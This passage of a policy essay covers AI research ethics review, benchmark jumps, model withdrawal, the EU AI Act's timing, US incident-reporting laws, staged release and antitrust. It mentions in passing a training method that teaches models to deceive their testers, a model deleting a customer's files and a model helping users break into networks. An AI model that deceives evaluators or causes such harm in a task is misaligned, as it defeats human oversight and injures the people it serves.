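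Since 2025, EMNLP, a conference on language technology, has tried publicity as an incentive by printing each accepted paper's checklist as an appendix, and authors who give misleading answers risk rejection (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined 3,214 of these checklists and found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Authors are supposed to explain each "no" answer, but about 45% of the explanations in the main part of the conference were blank or no longer than ten words.

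A short answer can be a good one, for instance in a paper on Latin grammar. A "yes" doesn't prove much, since Jinnath and Zhao found papers that pointed to a "limitations" section that covered only technical weaknesses. Still, many authors made little effort, though they apparently knew that anyone could read their answers.

### What authors change after an ethics flag

The best evidence about actual changes comes from ICLR, another leading AI conference, which publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Its reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) identified 2,498 flagged submissions from 2022 to 2026. Among these, it found 446 that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere, and compared the two versions of each.

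| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as more discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or evaluations | 5 | 1% |

In 17% of cases, the researchers changed how they did the work or released its results. Some added safety evaluations, some obtained approval from a review board, and some removed information that identified people. In the other 83%, they changed only the text or nothing at all.

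The true effect of the flags could be smaller than 17%, because authors might have made some of the changes anyway, and Nishi and colleagues did not compare the flagged papers with similar unflagged ones. It could also be larger, since their method misses projects that authors abandoned because of a flag and papers that ICLR accepted after the authors had made changes. Some flags may also have been mistaken, in which case leaving the research unchanged was right.

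Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise the paper's score. When ICLR rejected a paper, these concessions tended to disappear from the next version. Someone who read only the correspondence between reviewers and authors would therefore have concluded that the ethics review was working.

Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to interviews, but only three agreed, so few explained their reasons. One had rewritten the introduction and abstract and left the methods essentially unchanged. Another accepted several criticisms as fair but saw peer review as "an editorial process" that determines which stories people get to see. Authors with this attitude treat ethical objections much like complaints about presentation.

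Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit a paper, so that an independent reviewer can check what happened. This would close the most obvious gap with little extra work. They also suggest an ethics review before authors collect their data. Funders are probably better placed than conferences to run one, because they already deal with researchers at that stage, as Stanford's review does. A conference would have to review thousands of plans, many of which would never become papers.

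### Choices made above the project

Even a perfect review of every research project would miss some of the most important decisions about AI. Company leaders and investors decide whether to build a larger model, how soon to sell it and how much to spend on safety, and researchers don't submit those plans to a review panel.

GPT-3, the language model from which OpenAI later developed ChatGPT, illustrates the problem. Its paper contained the longest of the 2020 NeurIPS statements, which ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions. But OpenAI had already trained the model when the authors described its risks, and it began offering access to selected customers within weeks of the paper's first appearance. The statement could inform people about a strategy that OpenAI's leaders had chosen, but it came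 too late to help anyone question that strategy.

The sums of money differ too. The proposals Stanford reviewed in the first five years were worth about $67 million in total, while OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that training a single model, GPT-4, had cost more than $100 million.

Companies also have their own reviews. Microsoft's research division set up an ethics review programme in 2013, which helped inspire Stanford's, and the company also created Aether, an advisory committee on AI. The leading developers now test new models for dangerous abilities and publish frameworks that link the results to safeguards. These tests can have more effect than a conference checklist because a bad result can delay a product. But except where the law imposes duties, a company's leaders can rewrite its framework, and outsiders seldom learn how often a review has changed a decision.

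Company leaders can also remove the reviewers. In March 2023 the newsletter *Platformer* reported that Microsoft had dismissed the ethics and society team in its AI organisation while rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products. Microsoft kept a central office for responsible AI, but it cut this team even though the team had helped product designers apply the company's principles, which is close to what advocates of responsible innovation recommend.

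Supporters of project-level reflection can reply that it builds skills and norms that researchers keep when they move on. The Human Brain Project, for example, made ethics part of its training for young scientists. *Interdisciplinary and Collaborative Training in Neuroscience* describes a three-day workshop in Stockholm in 2018 and regular sessions at student conferences, which ethicists and scientists planned together. At Stanford, everyone surveyed was willing to go through the review again, and all those the panel had asked for a further response said they would do so voluntarily. One medical researcher said the review had sparked an interest in research ethics that they now wanted to pursue.

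These are statements of intention, and the ICLR results are a reason for caution about them. If reviewers had persuaded authors that a concern was serious, authors should have kept more of their concessions after rejection. But a critical comment from an anonymous reviewer is a poor way to teach anyone, so the results are weaker evidence about a long collaboration or a proper course. A fair test would follow researchers into projects that required no review and compare them with colleagues who had never had one.

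In at least one well-known case, the norms of AI staff changed a decision by company leaders. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees recognised the ethical question without a review panel, but they needed shared convictions and the confidence to act on them.

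In February 2025 Google removed the commitment on weapons from its principles. The employees had succeeded in 2018 partly because Google needed them and couldn't easily replace them, much as the Human Brain Project had needed neuroscientists. If AI systems take over more of the research, companies will depend less on such people, and their objections may have less influence.

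## Early and late control of general-purpose AI

Legislators trying to control general-purpose AI face a hard form of Collingridge's dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists diffuse, weakly defined capabilities among the most difficult risks to manage. A model that can write both a school timetable and a computer virus fits that description well. According to the article, an innovation's benefits tend to come at once and go to particular people, while its harms tend to come later and fall on everyone.

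### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general reasoning, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1%. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, puts the best early score at 0.50%.

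The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard setup that summer. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in September. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% in November.

The scores also depend heavily on how testers run the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup that lets the model keep its reasoning between moves and summarises older material instead of cutting it off. With a similar setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. An assessor who tested the model only in the standard setup would have underestimated what customers could get from it.

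ARC-AGI-3's designers wrongly expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games that the systems eventually solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in OpenAI's setup, needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, explain why such forecasts are difficult. As developers add data and computing power, a model's average error in predicting text falls fairly regularly. This does not show which practical tasks the model will be able to do, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Their example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI's o3 soon solved over a quarter of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*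 reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier.

All this concerns AI's abilities, whereas Collingridge worried about ignorance of social effects. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with fixed rules, and ARC Prize says that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. A labour ministry cannot tell from a high score how many clerks will lose their jobs. But its forecast has to start from some assumption about what AI can do, and an assumption made in March could be badly wrong by September.

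Some effects of AI were foreseeable however fast it developed. For example, once software could produce realistic pictures of people, anyone could predict that some users would make sexual pictures of people without their consent.

### Withdrawing a model

Collingridge's criteria give different results for the two main ways of releasing a model. A developer can host the model on its own servers and let customers use it over the internet, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training, so that anyone who has them can run a copy.

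| Criterion | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | The company can change or withdraw the model within hours or days | The developer can publish a better version but cannot replace existing copies |
| Control cost | Low for a single fault, higher once customers have built products on the model | Very high, because somebody would have to find every copy |
| Scale | A few companies run it in very large data centres | Training needs large data centres, but many people can run a copy on their own machines |
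| Competition | Rivals press the company to release early | Rivals can also build directly on the model |
| Entrenchment | Customers depend on a supplier who can change the model | Users can keep an old version for as long as they like |

A hosted model does well on the first two criteria. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025 because every copy ran on servers it controlled. The industry also has few companies, as nuclear power does, which makes them easier to supervise.

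However, a model can be hard to withdraw even when its developer can easily correct its faults. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026. If a hospital had built its patient records system around a model, its objections would have carried more weight than those of chatbot users. Withdrawing a model also does not remove what it has already produced, including code that other people now rely on.

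Collingridge's warning signs about scale apply more to data centres than to models. A company can replace a model within months, but a data centre needs years of planning, a lot of capital and its own power supply. Its owners then need customers for whatever models they have, so they have reason to oppose any rule that would leave it idle.

#### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, later corrections reach only the users who choose to adopt them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that people with the weights can remove the model's safeguards, often with very little computing power. The developer usually cannot monitor how these people use the model.

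Withdrawing an AI application achieves little once other people have copied it. In June 2019, for example, a programmer released DeepNude, which turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. He took it down within days of the first press reports, but other people had already copied it and kept distributing it.

Published weights have advantages, including for Collingridge's aim of keeping options open. A hospital that runs its own copy does not have to worry that a supplier will withdraw the model or raise the price, and researchers can examine it freely. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, though he expected that this might change. Collingridge treated flexibility and ease of correction as much the same thing, but here they conflict. Users gain flexibility because nobody else can take the model away, which also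 means that society can no longer correct a mistake.

The better control over hosted models may also be temporary. OpenAI presented its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model. Ball estimates that any given ability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning team in the contest accompanying ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline. Its builders designed it for these puzzles, so it cannot replace GPT-6.2 Astra. Still, a government that relies on its influence over a few hosts may have only months before others can offer similar abilities.

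### The AI Act as a test of timing

The European Union's AI Act, whose preamble uses the phrase "responsible innovation", is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI early. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue that the Act answers Collingridge's dilemma because the EU acted soon enough to prevent harm and left itself room to adapt. They point to the Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a system under the supervision of an authority that can stop the test if serious risks appear. Companies that follow the agreed plan do not risk a fine.

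The history of the Act gives a more mixed picture.

#### The proposal of 2021

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose, banning a few uses and imposing duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that selects job applicants. Researchers had already documented discrimination by such software, so people knew a good deal about these uses. Much could still be changed, since many employers and public offices had not yet bought such software.

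The proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for almost a year, so the Commission could have known that such models existed, though hardly how important they would become. The proposal was also organised by purpose, so it had no obvious place for a product whose purpose the customer chooses.

#### The rules added after ChatGPT

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the Council of member states and the European Parliament were still working on the EU's AI Act. The Council had already begun to discuss general-purpose systems, but the final rules took shape in 2023. These require developers to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer has further duties, including safety tests. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup>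 arithmetic operations.

By then legislators knew that many people would use these models and that the models often stated falsehoods. They did not know about reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from later training and from longer computation while they answer. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) warns that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete for this reason. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it, so the mistake is fairly easy to correct. Kolt and colleagues have a deeper objection to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which relies on "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". An effect that spreads unpredictably from one connected system to another may fall outside that definition until it has happened.

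Change had already become politically harder. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly to protect new European companies. Parliament and the Council nevertheless agreed on binding rules that December. These rules began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could not impose fines under them for another year.

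#### The postponement of 2026

The main high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the high-risk duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the duties for uses such as recruitment now start on December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for AI inside products that other safety laws cover, such as machinery, start on August 2, 2028, a delay of one year.

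When the Commission proposed the delay, it argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The dangers of recruitment software were better known in 2026 than in 2021, but companies still lacked knowledge of how to comply. A short delay for that reason is defensible, because companies can do little to meet a duty until someone has defined tests for it.

The delay still creates a problem of the kind Collingridge described. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly, so each month of delay adds to the number of systems that may be exempt. Officials will also wait longer for some of the evidence they need to judge whether the rules are right, because the duties include detailed record-keeping.

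#### The ban on "nudification" apps

The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people, and AI systems for making child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

Lawmakers had known of this harm for years. DeepNude dated from 2019, and Eguiluz and colleagues mention a case in the Spanish town of Almendralejo, where boys made fake nudes of girls they knew. That case became public in September 2023, three months before the negotiators agreed on the Act. The Commission's proposed amendment did not include a ban either. Legislators added one in 2026, after users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of women and children.

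Lawmakers had the knowledge but did not act until after a public scandal, so AI's speed does not explain the delay. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that major change in international institutions usually requires a crisis, and the same seems true of this smaller change.

Late control of these apps is still possible, because few people will defend them in public and no important service depends on them. Authorities can act against the companies that sell them and the app stores that carry them. They can do much less about a person who runs a published image model at home, whether the law is passed early or late.

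### Fifteen days or 72 hours

American states have focused on learning about harm sooner. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for these reports. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

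New York's deadline is one-fifth as long, but the benefit depends on what people can do with the report. If a hosted model has begun helping users break into computer networks, the company can switch that function off, and 12 more days of use could do much damage. If thieves have copied a model's weights, a fast report will not recover the weights, but it can give earlier warning to people the thieves might attack.

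A three-day report will also contain less than a 15-day one. After three days, investigators may know that a model deleted a customer's files but not why. The best arrangement would probably be a short warning within 72 hours and a fuller account after 15 days. A developer that operates in both states may do roughly this anyway.

These laws help people learn of harms sooner, but only when the harms are sudden and serious. Nobody would file an incident report about a gradual harm, such as trainee lawyers losing the ability to read a contract. A report also doesn't by itself oblige the developer to withdraw anything. Someone in the state government has to understand the report and have the legal power to act on it.

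### The argument for acting before the evidence is complete

Eguiluz and colleagues support early regulation with examples from other industries. In 1959 an air passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. The recent figure for the United States and the EU is 1 in 29 million, an improvement they credit partly to stricter rules. They also cite thalidomide, a drug that caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies and led the United States to require rigorous clinical trials.

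These are good arguments for regulation, but they give little support for regulating early. Legislators passed the drug law after the drug had harmed babies, and much of aviation's safety came from investigating crashes. Both cases suggest that late control can work very well if an industry's mistakes are visible and do not spread.

Kolt and colleagues have the stronger argument because they explain when waiting is dangerous. The burden of an early precaution often grows steadily, while the harm from a fault in a connected system may multiply. They compare this with a pandemic, in which closing a border helps most before anyone knows how bad the disease is.

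Suppose, with invented numbers, that early tests suggest a fault in a model that many electricity companies use. A precaution costs €10 million a month. If the fault is real, it does €1 million of damage in the first month, and the monthly damage doubles until somebody stops it. Final test results will arrive after *n* months, and the regulator can then prevent any further damage. Acting now costs €10*n* million, while waiting risks €(2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1) million of damage. Acting now is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 10*n*/(2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1).

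| Months until final results | Cost of precaution (€ million) | Damage if the fault is real (€ million) | Act now if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 3 | Never worthwhile |
| 6 | 60 | 63 | 95% |
| 8 | 80 | 255 | 31% |
| 12 | 120 | 4,095 | 3% |

The regulator should wait if the test results will arrive in two months, but should act on a fairly small suspicion if they will take a year. Quick testing is therefore valuable because it lets a government avoid unnecessary precautions. If the damage stayed at €1 million a month, the precaution would never be worth its cost.

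The argument therefore requires some knowledge of how the harm would spread, and Collingridge distrusted that kind of prediction. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely a system is connected to others, which an inspector can already do. But the harm from caution can multiply too. If the precaution delayed a tool that finds security holes, attackers might use those holes to spread through the same network. Hansson's test of alternative effects is useful for checking whether caution could just as plausibly cause a disaster of its own.

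### The argument for waiting

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arguments for and against regulating a new technology early. Detailed rules may fix early assumptions in law and discourage experiments. Large companies can more easily afford to comply than small ones, and they have more influence over how officials write the rules. Supporters of light regulation point to the internet, which grew quickly after American policy in the 1990s shielded it from much regulation. Their opponents reply that the same policy left social media companies free to do harm. Chesterman similarly compares two decades of inaction on social media with the American restrictions of 2001 on stem cell research, which he thinks made the country fall behind.

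AI offers good evidence for the worry about frozen assumptions. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that rules based on technical proxies, such as a model's size, miss some systems they should cover and cover others they shouldn't. A developer can avoid such a rule by training a smaller model that reaches the same ability in another way. Ball points out that a threshold meant for today's most advanced models will in time cover ordinary ones from small companies that cannot afford to comply.

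Regulators often avoid proxies by making rules about outcomes, such as a ban on discrimination in hiring that applies whether a person or a program makes the choice. Such rules work for single-purpose software because its maker can test it for that purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot test every use customers might find.

Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, since companies last longer than models. New York's revenue threshold partly does this, but it exempts small developers, and one of them could still publish the weights of a dangerous model.

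These arguments count more against bad early rules than against early action. A duty to report incidents or keep records assumes little about how the technology will develop, and it gives legislators evidence to use if they decide to do more.

### Rules that can change

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* rejects both waiting for definitive proof of every risk and imposing broad restrictions based on speculation. Most writers in this debate would agree, so the difficulty is in designing rules that avoid both. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma. Governments can keep rules flexible, or researchers can study possible futures early, including which rules people would accept in those futures.

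The Commission can change some provisions of the AI Act without a new law, and the Act relies on technical standards and a code of practice that are easier to revise than the Act itself. Kolt and colleagues observe that such mechanisms do not specify what information should lead to a change. They see some advantage in this, because nobody can list every contingency beforehand. But it also means an official under pressure can always call the evidence insufficient.

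Making rules easy to correct also makes them easy to weaken, especially when the companies that want weaker rules have more lobbyists than the public has. The amendment that added the ban on nudification apps also postponed the high-risk duties. In the United States, a 2023 executive order on AI imposed reporting duties, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Ball proposes a different kind of flexibility, in which the government would authorise several private bodies to set and check safety standards. Developers could choose whether to join one, and those that did would be protected from some lawsuits over what their customers do with a model. Such bodies could revise a standard faster than a parliament could, and a mistake by one would not bind the whole industry. But a body that competes for clients has a reason to be lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this,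 though much would depend on how strictly the government supervised the bodies.

#### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release follows Collingridge's advice, since a developer starts small, watches for mistakes and expands only if things go well. In 2019 OpenAI published the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it looked for signs of misuse. In September 2026 it offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and said all paying ChatGPT users would have it "over the coming days".

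A few days are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous fault occurs in one conversation out of 100,000, and that the first customers hold 20,000 conversations a day. After five days and 100,000 conversations, there is still a 37% chance (about *e*<sup>−1</sup>) that the fault has not occurred. The company has to wait about 15 days for a 95% chance that it occurs at least once, and somebody must then recognise it. No stage of this length could reveal slow effects, such as a loss of skill.

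Releasing a model in stages is useful only if a bad result at one stage can stop the next. A company that has already announced the date of the full release has a reason not to look too hard for problems. If the model's weights will be published, the stages have to come before publication, because the developer can't recall the weights once someone has copied them.

### Competitors who want to slow down

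*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that competitive pressure may lead developers to release a system even after discovering a risk in it. A developer that waits alone loses customers, and its rivals release their models anyway. Developers could avoid this problem by all waiting together, but competition law makes that difficult.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption that would let companies discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

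The subscribers have to prove there was an agreement. Executives who each say in public that slower progress would be safer have not necessarily made one. American courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. But antitrust law exists to stop competitors from limiting what they offer, and a private pact to delay new models would do that. Customers have reason to be suspicious, because a pact that the companies describe as a safety measure could also protect the leading companies' profits.

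The suit may discourage companies from sharing safety information as well as from making pacts. If one company found that a common training method teaches models to deceive their testers, its rivals would need to know at once. Telling them is quite different from agreeing on a release date, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the company to say nothing. Ball had warned in 2025 that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly with each other, and he recommended that a government or private body pass it on.

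In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it safe for companies to exchange test results, but it would not let them decide among themselves to slow down. It probably should not, since that decision affects everyone. A law requiring all companies to complete the same tests before release needs no agreement between competitors, although it binds only companies within its jurisdiction. Chesterman notes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

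### Assessing AI stage by stage

Grunwald would choose a method for each use of AI according to what people know about it. This helps because general-purpose AI is at all of his stages at once. Recruitment software is at the late stage, where assessors can test products and engineers can change them. AI agents that handle applications in a benefits office are closer to the middle stage, where assessors can use scenarios to work out what the office would need if the software failed. Systems that design their own successors still raise early-stage questions, such as what it would mean for a person to control research that no person can follow.

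Separating the uses would also have improved the AI Act's timing. An assessor in 2021 could have told legislators that they knew enough to ban nudification apps but too little to set a lasting threshold for large models. Legislators could then have passed the ban immediately and given the threshold an expiry date.

Hosted models, unlike the car, let assessors influence design after release, because developers adjust some models almost weekly, according to Ball. An assessor who works with the company could use a complaint from benefit claimants to shape the next update. This opportunity largely ends when a developer publishes a model's weights.

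Grunwald's scheme of stages fails when a general-purpose model moves from one stage to another before an assessment is finished. In the summer of 2026, a technology assessment office could have started a study of agents based on a 7.8% score. Even if it had worked as fast as TAB did on ChatGPT, a model that scored 62.7% might have been on sale before the study was published. The scheme depends on a product taking shape slowly enough for people to see which stage it has reached, but a customer can create a new use for a general-purpose model in an afternoon by writing different instructions.

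Assessors can save some of the lost time by preparing their advice in advance, and Grunwald's if/then chains suit this well. Parliament could decide now that if a model can break into a well-defended network without help, its developer must not publish the weights until an independent body has approved the safeguards. The debate about values would then be settled before the ability appeared, and only the testing would be left to do. This works for dangers that somebody has thought of and knows how to measure. It also requires an up-to-date test, run with the setup that customers will use.
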